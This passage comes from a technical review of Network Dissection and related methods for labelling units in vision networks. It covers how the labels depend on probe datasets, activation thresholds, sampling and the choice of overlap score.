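The same unit would be an unusually clear dog detector with Pascal but would fail the cut-off for "dog" with ADE20K. The calculation probably understates the ADE20K IoU a little, because with fewer dogs in the images the unit would have a lower activation threshold and would probably be active on more than a third of the dog pixels. But even if it were active on all of them, its IoU could not exceed 0.05/0.5, or 0.10.

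The rest of the unit's active area in ADE20K has to fall on whatever activates the unit most strongly after dogs. If enough of it lies on one listed concept, the unit gets that concept's name. This may have happened to unit 257. Its IoU of 0.279 for "bus" is very high for this method, while its IoU for "tent" barely passes the cut-off. A bus unit shown few buses might well respond to tents, which can also be large and boxy, but nobody has checked this for unit 257.

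Other ways of linking concepts to a network have the same problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested TCAV, which looks for a direction in the combined activity of a layer's units that separates images with a concept from images without it. They computed directions for 32 concepts, once with ADE20K and once with Pascal. Each direction recognised its concept well within its own dataset, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Changing the overlap score alone would therefore not remove the dependence on the images.

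### Do these units respond to both concepts?

The two sets of labels could both be partly right. Unit 239 might respond to both pool tables and horses, and each dataset would then have revealed only one of them. Researchers call a unit with several unrelated meanings polysemantic.

Ramaswamy and colleagues rejected the explanation that these units respond to both concepts. If they did, the researchers reasoned, both concepts should pass the cut-off of 0.04 on the same dataset. This happened for only 7 of the 69 units. One of them is unit 383, for which "bed" and "curtain" both pass on ADE20K. For unit 239, by contrast, "horse" scores only 0.011 on ADE20K and "pool table" scores zero on Pascal.

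This test is weaker than it looks, because a rare concept gets a low IoU even when the unit responds to it strongly. Suppose a unit is active on a third of all pool-table pixels and a third of all horse pixels, in a dataset where pool tables cover 0.2% of the pixels and horses 0.02%. "Pool table" scores 0.105 and "horse" scores 0.013, close to unit 239's actual score for "horse" on ADE20K. In a dataset with the two frequencies swapped, the scores swap too. The unit is polysemantic by construction, but it would be labeled "pool table" on the first dataset and "horse" on the second, and the other concept would score well below 0.04 each time.

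Many of the low scores probably result from differences in how the datasets name the same object. The Pascal label scores 0.0 on ADE20K for 40 of the 69 units, and in 18 of these cases the label is "bus", "airplane" or "train". Elsewhere in the supplement, the ADE20K labels include "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train". Broden was supposed to merge such synonyms, but they evidently remained separate in these results. A zero for "bus" on ADE20K therefore probably means that no mask there has that name, and it doesn't show whether the unit responds to buses.

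A missing score can't be higher than the winning label's score. "Tent" won for unit 257 on ADE20K with 0.042, so "autobus" scored at most 0.042. For unit 104, "cradle" won with 0.081, so "autobus" could have scored as much as 0.081, twice the cut-off. In these cases, Ramaswamy and colleagues would have to match the names before they could use the table to answer their question.

The reply therefore doesn't show whether the units are polysemantic. A better test would show the network equal numbers of horses and pool tables, use the same activation threshold for all the pictures, and compare how strongly the unit responds to each. If the unit responded strongly only to horses, the "pool table" label would be a product of the dataset. If it responded strongly to both, each label would be correct but incomplete.

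### Images like the training images

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing probe images that resemble the ones the network learned from. To estimate the resemblance, they took the scene classifier, which was trained on Places365, and retrained only its last layer on each probe dataset to reproduce the original network's predictions. The retrained classifier matched 75.7% of those predictions with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal. They concluded that ADE20K is somewhat closer than Pascal to Places365, but still far from covering it.

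They describe these figures as an upper limit on how much of the network a probe dataset can explain, which seems too strong. Pascal has half as many images as ADE20K, and if 60% of each dataset was used for retraining, as in their other experiments, the last layer was trained on an average of about 17 Pascal images or 32 ADE20K images for each of 365 scene classes. Having so few examples may explain some of the shortfall, and some of the gap between the two datasets may be due to their sizes.

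Better evidence for the recommendation comes from units whose meaning is already known. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, labelled the output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each output unit stands for one of 1,000 classes, so the correct label is the name of the class. Their method compares a unit's activity across the probe images with how well CLIP matches each image to each word, and it needs no masks. They kept the list of 1,000 class names fixed and changed only the images:

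| Probe images | Output units with the correct label |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) | 46.2% |
| Broden | 70.5% |
| ImageNet validation images | 95.0% |
| ImageNet validation images and Broden | 95.4% |

Only the images differed, so they must account for the difference between 46.2% and 95.0%. Adding Broden's images to ImageNet's did no harm, which suggests that a probe dataset can contain unfamiliar pictures if it also contains enough familiar ones. The percentages don't apply to Network Dissection, because CLIP-Dissect is not an overlap method and output units are easier to label than units inside the network.

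Network Dissection probably depends on the probe images even more than CLIP-Dissect does. With CIFAR-100 as the probe dataset, which has no pictures of dogs or birds, CLIP-Dissect still found the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird units. An overlap method could not have found any of these labels, because a concept with no pixels in the probe dataset always has an IoU of zero.

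A label can have a high IoU even when the images don't suit the network. When La Rosa and Gilpin probed their bird classifier with ADE20K's scenes, a unit got the label "pool table" with a high score. They regard this label as an artefact of showing the network objects it never saw in training, and they advise against probing with a dataset from another domain. In a sense "pool table" is still a correct label, since the unit is active on pool tables, but it can't help explain how the network tells one bird from another.

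Unfamiliar images can be useful. A team that wants to know how a scene classifier might fail on street photographs from another country should probe it with such photographs, whatever it was trained on. The team should then report the label as a description of the unit's behaviour on those photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues similarly conclude that explanations hold only for images drawn from the same distribution as the probe dataset.

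The recommendation is also hard to follow with human-annotated masks. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that few large datasets have concept labels, so researchers end up using Broden or CUB. Users often have to either keep the human masks and use images that don't meet the recommendation, or use suitable images with masks from a segmentation model.

Combining several sources in Broden doesn't solve this problem. Broden has about two ADE20K images for every Pascal image, and that ratio depends on which annotated collections existed in 2017. A different ratio might give a unit like 239 a different label.

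Ramaswamy and colleagues tested Network Dissection on only one network, with one pair of datasets, and they list this as a limitation. The proportion of changed labels could be quite different for other networks or datasets. But the arithmetic of rare concepts applies to any network, so labels will always depend somewhat on the dataset.

### How many images are enough

Even a probe dataset of the right kind is only a sample. Another sample from the same source would give slightly different scores, and sometimes a different label. Yan and colleagues derived a limit on this sampling error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the IoU measured for one concept differs from its true value by no more than

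$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The logarithm is natural, and $n$ counts only the samples in which the unit is active or the concept is present. Images with neither don't affect the IoU, so adding more of them doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

The formula covers one concept chosen in advance. Network Dissection picks the best of many, and with more candidates there is a greater chance that one of them scores too high by luck. Yan and colleagues correct for this by dividing $\delta$ by the number of concepts $|C|$:

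$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Broden has 1,197 concepts. Suppose a user wants 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$) that every score is within 0.01 of its true value. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\log(2 \times 1{,}197 / 0.05)}{2 \times 0.01^2} = \frac{10.78}{0.0002} \approx 54{,}000$$

About 18,000 samples would be enough for a single concept, so correcting for the long list of concepts roughly triples the number needed. Halving the permitted error to 0.005 would quadruple that number.

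The guarantee is weaker for the winning label than for individual scores. The winning label's score may be too high by $r$ and the best concept's score too low by $r$, so the winning label's true IoU could be up to $2r$, or 0.02, below the best concept's. In the earlier example, "grass" scored 0.111 and "tree" 0.091. If those were the true values, about 54,000 samples would be just enough to guarantee that "grass" wins.

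It is not obvious whether to count pixels or images as samples. Yan and colleagues assume independent samples and treat a unit as giving one value per image. Network Dissection pools pixels, but neighbouring pixels are far from independent. A photograph of one horse may have 10,000 horse pixels, and these are not 10,000 independent samples, so it is safer to count images.

An AlexNet conv5 unit typically exceeds its threshold in about 53,000 grid cells across Broden's 63,305 images. If each image where the unit is active has four such cells, the unit is active in about 13,400 images. An ordinary object concept adds only a few hundred more. With $n = 13{,}400$, $r$ is 0.020 and the guarantee for the label is 0.040, which equals the IoU cut-off and is almost useless for a unit with an IoU of 0.05.

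The bound is a worst case, and the real error is usually much smaller. The formula must hold for any IoU, including values near 0.5, where random variation is greatest. It also doesn't account for many concepts being related, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. If each image counts as one sample, an IoU of 0.05 measured on 13,400 images has a standard error of about 0.002, a tenth of the bound. Sampling error this small matters mainly when two concepts have almost the same score.

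### Resampling the same dataset

Yan and colleagues measured the stability of labels directly with the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique that imitates drawing new samples. They picked images at random from the probe dataset, allowing repeats, until they had as many as in the original. Some images therefore appeared several times and others not at all. They built 100 datasets this way, labelled the units with each one, and counted how often each unit got each label.

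They compared Network Dissection with CLIP-Dissect, first on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and then on two newer networks, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Base. The first two columns of figures show how often, on average, a unit received its most frequent label. The last two show how many different labels it took to cover 90% of the runs.

| Network | Top label, Network Dissection | Top label, CLIP-Dissect | Labels for 90%, Network Dissection | Labels for 90%, CLIP-Dissect |
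|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% | 2.08 | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% | 1.34 | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% | 6.99 | 5.61 |

On ResNet-50, Network Dissection was the more stable method. Yan and colleagues suggest that using the location of a unit's activity in the image may help. That can't be the whole explanation, because Network Dissection uses location on ConvNeXt-Base too, and its top label there came up in barely more than a quarter of the runs. Yan and colleagues don't explain the reversal. The highest-scoring concepts for ConvNeXt's units may have nearly equal scores, so that small changes in the sample are enough to reorder them.

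Even on ResNet-50, 79.2% means that about one run in five gave a label other than the unit's usual one. A user who labels each unit once, as nearly everyone does, would not notice the variation. The bootstrap doesn't have to add much running time, because the network needs to process each image only once. With CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base, 100 resamples added about 30%.

Yan and colleagues use the counts to replace the single label with a set of labels. They add labels, most frequent first, until the set covers at least 95 of the 100 runs, and they derive a minimum probability that the set contains the right concept. This guarantee assumes that the right concept is in the vocabulary and that its true score is higher than every other concept's by some margin. If a unit responds to a concept outside the vocabulary, the set may be small and stable even though every label in it is wrong.

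The derivation also treats the 100 runs as independent trials, but they are not, because they all draw on the same original images. If those images are misleading, most of the runs will be misleading in the same way. The set of labels is useful for describing how close the competition between labels was, but its stated probability is less trustworthy.

### Adding noise to the images

A label can also change when the same pictures drop slightly in quality. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) added random noise to the probe images of a VGG16 scene classifier. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or about 5 of the usual 255 brightness steps. The pictures looked unchanged even at 0.05.

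Their headline result is that noise of 0.02 changed the descriptions of up to 28% of units in the deeper layers. That figure belongs to MILAN, a method that writes a short phrase about the image regions that activate a unit most. Phrases can vary in many small ways, and Srivastava and colleagues had to choose a similarity score below which two phrases counted as different. Network Dissection was much steadier:

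| Layer of VGG16 | Labels changed, noise 0.02 | Labels changed, noise 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| conv3_3 | 0% | 0.8% |
| conv4_3 | 1.2% | 6.1% |
| conv5_3 (deepest) | 5.9% | 17.8% |

These figures are for Gaussian noise. Bernoulli noise, which takes only two values, changed more labels in the deepest layer, 12.5% at 0.02 and 41.6% at 0.05. Srivastava and colleagues showed that deliberately altering fewer than 10% of the probe images can change the labels of more than 80% of units in the higher layers.

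Adding random noise to the images doesn't change the concept masks or how often each concept appears, so it can change a unit's label only by changing the unit's activations. Mild Gaussian noise changes the labels of about 6% of units, which is reassuring for most purposes. It is still useful to know which units these are, because a label that depends on invisible noise is a poor basis for an explanation.

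### Why a stable label can change with the dataset

Network Dissection's labels seem stable in the bootstrap on ResNet-50, where a unit's usual label came up in about four runs out of five, but much less so in the comparison of ADE20K with Pascal, where about half of the units changed their label. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the networks and datasets were different, but there is also a general reason to expect such a gap.

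Resampling hardly changes what a dataset contains. Pascal has about 1,200 pictures with dogs. A bootstrap resample would nearly always have between 1,100 and 1,300 of them, so the share of dog pictures would stay close to 12%. It would also show the same dogs, photographed in the same style. Replacing Pascal with ADE20K cuts the share to 0.5%, a 24-fold drop that sampling error could not plausibly produce.

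The bootstrap tests stability only across resamples of one dataset. The error bound is limited in the same way, because the "true" IoU is the value over an unlimited supply of images from the same source. The unit has one true IoU for "horse" on images like Pascal's and another on images like ADE20K's, and the bound doesn't limit the difference between them.

Collecting more images from the same source can therefore make a label more certain, but it can't show whether the label depends on that source. With ten times as many pictures from Pascal, "horse" might become a nearly certain label for unit 239, and with ten times as many from ADE20K, "pool table" might too. To check for this dependence, a user has to probe the unit with images from a second source, after making sure that both sources use the same names for the same things.

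## The activation threshold

The activation threshold sets a fixed share of pixels as active, regardless of how common a concept is. Dogs are rare in ADE20K, so even a unit that detected them perfectly could reach an IoU of at most 0.10. A similar cap applies to every concept, including very common ones.

### The highest IoU a concept can reach

Suppose a unit's activation mask fills a fraction $m$ of the scored pixels and a concept fills a fraction $p$. The intersection can't be larger than the smaller mask, and the union can't be smaller than the larger one, so

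$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(m,p)}{\max(m,p)}$$

A unit reaches this ceiling only when one mask lies entirely inside the other. With $m$ at 0.5%, a concept must fill between 0.02% (0.04 × 0.5%) and 12.5% (0.5%/0.04) of the pixels to reach the IoU cut-off of 0.04. No unit can qualify as a detector of a concept outside this range, however well it responds to that concept.

Concepts inside the limits don't have equal chances of passing either. A concept that fills 0.5% of the pixels passes the cut-off when about 8% of the unit's active pixels lie on it. Broden's eleven colours together cover every pixel, so the average colour fills about 9%. A colour of that size passes only when about 74% of the active pixels lie on it.

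The choice of threshold can decide which label a unit gets. Suppose the threshold keeps the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. Buildings fill 5% of the pixels, and doors, which also count as building, fill 0.5%. All of the unit's active pixels lie on buildings, and a fifth of them lie on doors. "Building" scores 0.5/5, or 0.10, and "door" scores 0.1/(0.5 + 0.5 − 0.1), or 0.11, so the unit is labeled a door detector. If the threshold drops to the top 1% and the extra pixels follow the same pattern, "building" scores 0.20 and "door" scores 0.15, so the label changes to "building" even though the unit's activations are the same.

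The limits of 0.02% and 12.5% are approximate because the 0.5% quota applies to the whole dataset, while each concept's IoU uses only the images annotated for its category, where $m$ can differ from 0.5%. For example, a unit that responds to textures might be active on 2% of the pixels in Broden's texture images, which are roughly a tenth of the total, and on about 0.3% elsewhere. An average texture fills about 2% of the texture images, so its highest possible IoU with this unit would be close to 1. If $m$ were 0.5%, that maximum would be about 0.24.

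Zhou and colleagues tried activation thresholds from the top 0.25% to the top 4% on AlexNet's conv5. The ceiling gives these limits for that range:

| Share of positions above the threshold | Smallest concept that can reach 0.04 | Largest concept that can reach 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.01% of pixels | 6.25% of pixels |
| 0.5% (original method) | 0.02% | 12.5% |
| 1% (2020 version) | 0.04% | 25% |
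| 4% | 0.16% | 100% |

Zhou and colleagues found fewer objects with thresholds tighter than 0.5%. With looser ones, more units got general labels such as colours and textures. One unit responded to paintings at the 0.5% threshold and another to horses, but at looser thresholds both matched "brown" best. They conclude that a tight threshold shows what is specific to a unit, and for these two units it clearly gives the more useful label. But loosening the threshold would also favour large concepts because it raises the maximum IoU they can reach. If brown fills 15% of the pixels, its IoU can't exceed 0.033 at the 0.5% threshold, even for a unit that responds only to brown.

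### Small objects on a coarse grid

The threshold also interacts with the enlargement of the activation map. Suppose a single grid cell exceeds the threshold and its neighbours are at zero. Bilinear interpolation turns the cell into a smooth bump that falls to zero at the centres of the neighbouring cells. If $r$ is the threshold divided by the cell's value, the part of the bump above the threshold has an area, measured in grid cells, of

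$$4\,(1 - r + r \ln r)$$

A cell in AlexNet's conv5 covers about 305 pixels of the input. When its value is twice the threshold, the active patch is 0.61 cells, or about 187 pixels. At four times the threshold, the patch grows to 1.61 cells, or about 492 pixels.

An object of 8 by 8 pixels covers 64 pixels. Even if the patch covers it completely, the IoU within that image is at most 0.34 in the first case and 0.13 in the second, so a stronger response to the small object lowers the score. The rest of the patch falls on whatever surrounds the object. A unit that detects doorknobs may get the label "door" because its active patches lie mostly or wholly on doors.

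Zhou and colleagues also warn that enlarged maps can be out of place by a few pixels. A sideways shift of 3 pixels reduces the IoU of two identical 8-by-8 squares from 1 to 0.45. With 80-by-80 squares, the same shift leaves it at 0.93.

### Five ranges instead of one

La Rosa and colleagues replaced the single threshold with several ranges of activation. For each unit, they collected all the non-zero values of the enlarged activation maps and divided them into five groups with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby values. Each group's lowest and highest values set a range, and the range's mask contains every pixel whose activation falls within it. Each mask gets the label with the highest IoU. A label can join up to three concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT, so they call the result clustered compositional explanations.

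Searching for these labels used to take about an hour per unit, which made five searches impractical. La Rosa and colleagues reduced the time to under two minutes by first calculating an upper limit on each candidate's IoU from the sizes and positions of the concept masks. The program then skips any candidate whose limit is too low for it to have the highest IoU.

The activation ranges were set with k-means instead of equal percentiles because percentiles can split the responses to one concept between ranges. But k-means doesn't use the concepts either, so its boundaries may not fall where a unit's meaning changes. Using five ranges was a practical choice, because with more, most labels were repeats.

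The main results come from the last layer of ResNet18, with ADE20K as the probe dataset:

| Activations labelled | Concepts per label | IoU | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5%, Network Dissection | 1 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Top 0.5%, compositional | up to 3 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Range 1 (lowest) | up to 3 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Range 2 | up to 3 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
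| Range 3 | up to 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Range 4 | up to 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Range 5 (highest) | up to 3 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The second row is the fairer comparison for the five ranges, because longer labels raise the IoU by themselves. Widening the range from the top 0.5% of activations to range 5 hardly changed the IoU but raised activation coverage from 0.15 to 0.22. The labels therefore account for more of the unit's activity in range 5, though 78% of the active pixels there still lie outside the label.

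The labels for the lowest activation range are the least informative in the table, even though IoU and activation coverage rise at every step towards that range. The higher scores therefore don't show that weak activations are the easiest to name.

### Labels for random activity

La Rosa and colleagues noticed that the labels for ranges 1 and 2 were often unions of colours, such as "black or blue or grey", and that the same few labels recurred across units. They then ran the procedure on untrained networks, whose filters still had random values, and found that all five ranges got labels of this kind. They call the labels that the search returns when activations are random "default labels", and they call a range with a default label "unspecialised".

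The arithmetic of IoU explains why random activity ends up with colours. If the active pixels fall at random, a fraction $p$ of them will lie on the concept by chance, and the expected IoU is roughly

$$\frac{mp}{m + p - mp}$$

This value grows with $p$ and approaches $m$ as the label comes to cover everything. The search therefore gets the highest IoU by joining the most widespread concepts with OR, and the common colours are among the most widespread. Chance contributes an IoU of at most 0.005 for the top 0.5%, far below the cut-off of 0.04, but it can contribute 0.33 for a range that fills a third of the pixels. The cut-off does not rule out chance overlap there, and the average IoU of 0.27 in range 1 could be entirely due to chance.

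Whether a range of activations is unspecialised depends more on how close it is to zero than on whether it is the lowest. In a sample of 128 units from ResNet18, range 1, the lowest, was unspecialised in 93% of units, range 2 in 37%, range 3 in 1%, and ranges 4 and 5 in none. The layer ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so its lowest activations are also the closest to zero. La Rosa and colleagues also examined a layer of DenseNet161 without a ReLU, where values can be negative and those near zero fall in the middle. There, range 3 was unspecialised in 95% of units, and ranges 1 and 5 in only 5% each.

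The untrained networks are also a useful control for ordinary Network Dissection. Random filters didn't produce the specific labels found in the upper activation ranges of trained networks, so the search alone can't explain those labels, though any one of them could still be wrong. An unspecialised range may still carry information, since the unit could be responding weakly to something the vocabulary can't describe.

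### How labels change with activation strength

La Rosa and colleagues tested how the threshold affects the kind of label a unit receives. They labelled 100 units using the top 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of activations, and then using the lowest activations in bands of the same sizes. Wider bands produced more colour labels and narrower bands produced more object labels. Zhou and colleagues had found the same pattern with fewer thresholds.

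La Rosa and colleagues doubt that mask size explains this, because colours and objects have similar average areas but move in opposite directions. But the ceiling depends on how much of the whole dataset a concept fills, not on its area within an image. In Broden, the average colour appears in about 120 times as many images as the average object, so with the same area per image it fills about 120 times as much of the dataset. Their other argument is better. Bands of equal size at the top and bottom of the activations gave different mixes of labels, which size can't explain, so strong and weak activations of the same unit do seem to fall on different things.

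In ReLU layers, the labels often become more specific as activation rises, a pattern that La Rosa and colleagues call progressive specialisation. Low ranges match general concepts such as building or sky, and higher ranges match more complex objects. Unit 455 matches streets in every range, but in narrower contexts as activation rises. A label based on only the top 0.5% of activations would describe just the narrowest context and make the unit look more selective than it is. Other units match unrelated concepts in different ranges. Unit 368 matches windmills, closets and amusement parks, and a subjective count puts the share of such units at about 85%.

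Some of this progression may come from enlarging the activation map. La Rosa and colleagues observe that lower activations tend to surround the objects that higher activations pick out. Interpolation would produce such rings around any strong response, because it makes the values fall gradually from the peak. For a 224-pixel input, ResNet18's last layer has a 7 by 7 grid, so the rings can be about 32 pixels wide. A unit that responded only to cars would then have middle activations on the road around them, and those activations could be labelled "road". Labelling the original grid values would show how much of the progression remains without interpolation.

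### A separate threshold for each concept

A fixed quota suits concepts of some sizes better than others, whereas a threshold chosen separately for each concept can adapt to its size. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues set the threshold $t_{u,c}$ for unit $u$ and concept $c$ by

$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I(r_u^{\uparrow} > t;\; s_c)}{H(r_u^{\uparrow} > t,\; s_c)}$$

Here $r_u^{\uparrow}$ is the enlarged activation map and $s_c$ is the concept mask. The numerator $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a pixel is active reduces the uncertainty about whether it belongs to the concept. The denominator $H$ is the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about activity and concept membership together. The ratio is 0 when they are independent and 1 when each fully determines the other.

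Suppose a concept fills 10% of the pixels. At a tight threshold, the unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels, all of them in the concept, which gives a ratio of 0.03 and an IoU of 0.05. At a looser threshold, the unit is active on 10% of the pixels, and 60% of those are in the concept, which gives a ratio of 0.17 and an IoU of 0.43. The rule picks the looser threshold, which raises the unit's IoU from barely passing to excellent.

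Choosing the threshold with the highest IoU would be simpler, but a unit could then score well just by being active everywhere. If walls fill 30% of the picture area, a mask that covers every pixel has an IoU of 0.30 with "wall". That mask has zero mutual information with "wall", so Bau and colleagues' rule would not favor it. They also select the threshold on separate validation pictures, which limits how much a lucky choice can raise a concept's score.

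These IoUs are not comparable with those from a fixed quota. Bau and colleagues report an IoU of 0.34 for a table unit in a dining-room generator, which is high even for their method. Some of the difference from the usual 0.05 to 0.10 in classifiers must come from the threshold rule. They returned to a fixed quota in the 2020 study, using the top 1% for both the classifier and the generator. That makes the two networks more comparable, though a quota that suits the concepts in street photographs may suit those in generated kitchens less well.

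A looser threshold can also give a label that doesn't match a unit's strongest responses. People who saw the 20 pictures that most activated one unit in a living-room generator, where the highlighted regions were mostly sofas, called it a sofa unit. The automatic method counted activity in 1,000 pictures, where the highlighted regions were mostly ceilings, and labelled the unit "ceiling". Both labels are accurate for the activations they cover.

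### Whether strong activations matter most

The case for labelling only the top 0.5% would be stronger if those activations did most of the work in the network. La Rosa and colleagues tested this by masking the activations in each range and counting how often the network's prediction changed:

| Activations masked | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 12.9% |
| Range 1 (lowest) | 9.7% |
| Range 2 | 12.9% |
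| Range 3 | 12.3% |
| Range 4 | 11.6% |
| Range 5 (highest) | 13.8% |

They conclude that the network uses the full spectrum of activations. The figures do show that it uses weaker ones too, including the mostly unspecialised range 1. But the comparison doesn't account for how many activations each row removes. Masking 0.5% of positions changed as many predictions as masking all of range 2, which probably contains many more positions. Each strong activation therefore seems to matter much more than each weak one. Masking equal numbers of positions from every range would have tested this directly.

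Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured the influence of single units in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero and recorded, for each validation image, how much the network's accuracy and loss changed. Then they ranked the images by the unit's average activation and added up the changes, ignoring their sign:

| Images that most activate the unit | Share of its influence, all layers | Share of its influence, last group of layers |
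|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

Images in the top 0.2% by activation each have nearly eight times the influence of an average image, but they are so few that they account for only 1.5% of the total. Oikarinen and Weng argue that explanations based on the highest activations are therefore insufficient, and that Network Dissection's top 0.5% threshold has similar problems.

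The 1.5% figure doesn't apply directly to Network Dissection, which selects positions rather than whole images. With 49 positions per image in the last layers, the top 0.5% of positions could be spread over as many as a quarter of the images. Ignoring the sign also counts small, haphazard changes in loss as influence, which probably inflates the share of the weaker half. With both corrections, the strongest activations would look more important than they do in the table, but they would still be unlikely to account for most of a unit's influence, because the shares rise so gradually.

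### Scores that use the full range

Some methods avoid the problem by not setting a threshold. INVERT, the method in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023), scores a concept by its AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. *CoSy* (2024) notes that INVERT needs labelled images but no concept masks.

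For unit 269 in the last group of layers of a ResNet18, concepts with a high AUC also tended to have a high IoU, but the top three concepts differed. Throne room, indoor apse and fur had the highest AUCs, while nursery, cradle and attic had the highest IoUs. The INVERT paper favours the AUC labels because they look more like the four images that activate the unit most. This is an odd test for AUC, which covers the full range of activations, because it uses only the strongest ones.

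AUC has the opposite bias to a quota when a concept is rare. Suppose 10 of 20,000 images show a throne room, and all 10 are among the 1,000 that activate a unit most. The AUC for "throne room" is at least 0.95, even though the other 990 images show something else. The score is evidence that throne rooms activate the unit, but not that most images that activate it show throne rooms.

Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a unit as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts. They fit the weights to the unit's average activation on all the training images, not just those that activate it most, and check how well the predictions correlate with its activation on new images. Like INVERT, their method discards the location of the activity, but it can show how a unit's meaning changes with the strength of its activation. Unit 136 in the last group of layers of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and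 skiing, but also responds to dog-like animals at lower activations, which a label based only on the highest activations would miss.

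## The overlap score and its cut-off

Network Dissection uses the IoU to choose a unit's label and, with the cut-off of 0.04, to decide whether the unit counts as a detector. There is good evidence that the IoU is a reasonable way to rank concepts, though not the best available. Much less evidence supports the cut-off.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the choice of score with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A hypothetical unit is active on the dogs and the cat, so its correct label is "pet".

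| Label | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect activation coverage because every picture that activates the unit shows an animal, but the three pictures that don't activate it also show animals. "Dog" has perfect detection accuracy because the unit is active on every dog, but it is also active on the cat. Either mismatch makes the union larger than the intersection, so only "pet" gets an IoU of 1.

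Oikarinen and colleagues call activation coverage "recall" and detection accuracy "precision" in their tables, because they treat the unit's activity as the thing to predict.

Many evaluations show people only the images that activate a unit most and ask whether the label fits them. This measures only activation coverage, so it can't detect a label that is too broad. The raters never see the pictures of the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which are the evidence against "animal", and showing them more of the top images wouldn't help.

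Mixing in a few random images helps only a little. Oikarinen and colleagues tested samples of 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. Suppose the correct concept appears in 1% of images and the label wrongly covers another 1%. The chance that at least one of the 25 random images comes from that second 1% is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%. In their simulation of this case, a correlation score computed on such samples fell in only 22.6% of trials.

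### Two tests for eighteen scores

Oikarinen and colleagues compare 18 scores by taking a unit's correct concept and altering its labels in two ways. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the labels, which imitates a concept that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds labels to random inputs until their number doubles, which imitates a concept that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. To pass, a score must fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units in each test, both for real units and for simulated units that match their concept perfectly.

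These are the results for some of the scores on real units, averaged over eight settings that include image classifiers, models of bird attributes and language models:

| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
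| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Activation coverage | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Detection accuracy | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| AUC, as in INVERT | 52.8% | 100.0% | No |
| Plain accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |

Only five of the 18 pass. Correlation compares the unit's activation with the presence of the concept and needs no activation threshold. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) combines those two ratios over a range of thresholds. F1, the harmonic mean of activation coverage and detection accuracy, equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so it always ranks concepts in the same order as IoU.

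Most of the failures come from rare concepts. If a concept appears in one image out of 1,000, doubling its labels changes only one more image, and plain accuracy hardly changes. The IoU excludes images where the unit is inactive and the concept is absent, so for a unit that matches its concept perfectly, either test cuts the IoU from 1 to about 0.5, however rare the concept is.

One setting pulls down the IoU's average on missing labels. On the output units of a Places365 classifier, the IoU fell for only 56.8% of units, compared with 95% or more in each of the other seven settings. A very tight activation threshold would explain this, and Oikarinen and colleagues did tune the threshold separately for each score on such units. Suppose a scene class has 100 images and the unit is active on only four, all of them in the class. The IoU is 4/100, or 0.040. If the test deletes 50 labels, including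 two of these four, the IoU drops to 2/52, or 0.038. If it deletes only one of the four, the IoU rises to 3/51, or 0.059, so whether the score falls is mostly a matter of chance.

Network Dissection has the same weakness. When a concept is much larger than the activation mask, it makes up nearly all of the union, so the IoU is almost the same as detection accuracy, which fails the missing-labels test. A unit active only on buildings could get the label "door" this way at the 0.5% threshold.

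### Broad labels at low scores

The extra-labels result looks safer, at 99.8%, but it depends on the added labels being random. Adding pixels to a concept raises the IoU whenever

$$\frac{\text{added pixels where the unit is active}}{\text{added pixels where it is inactive}} > \mathrm{IoU}$$

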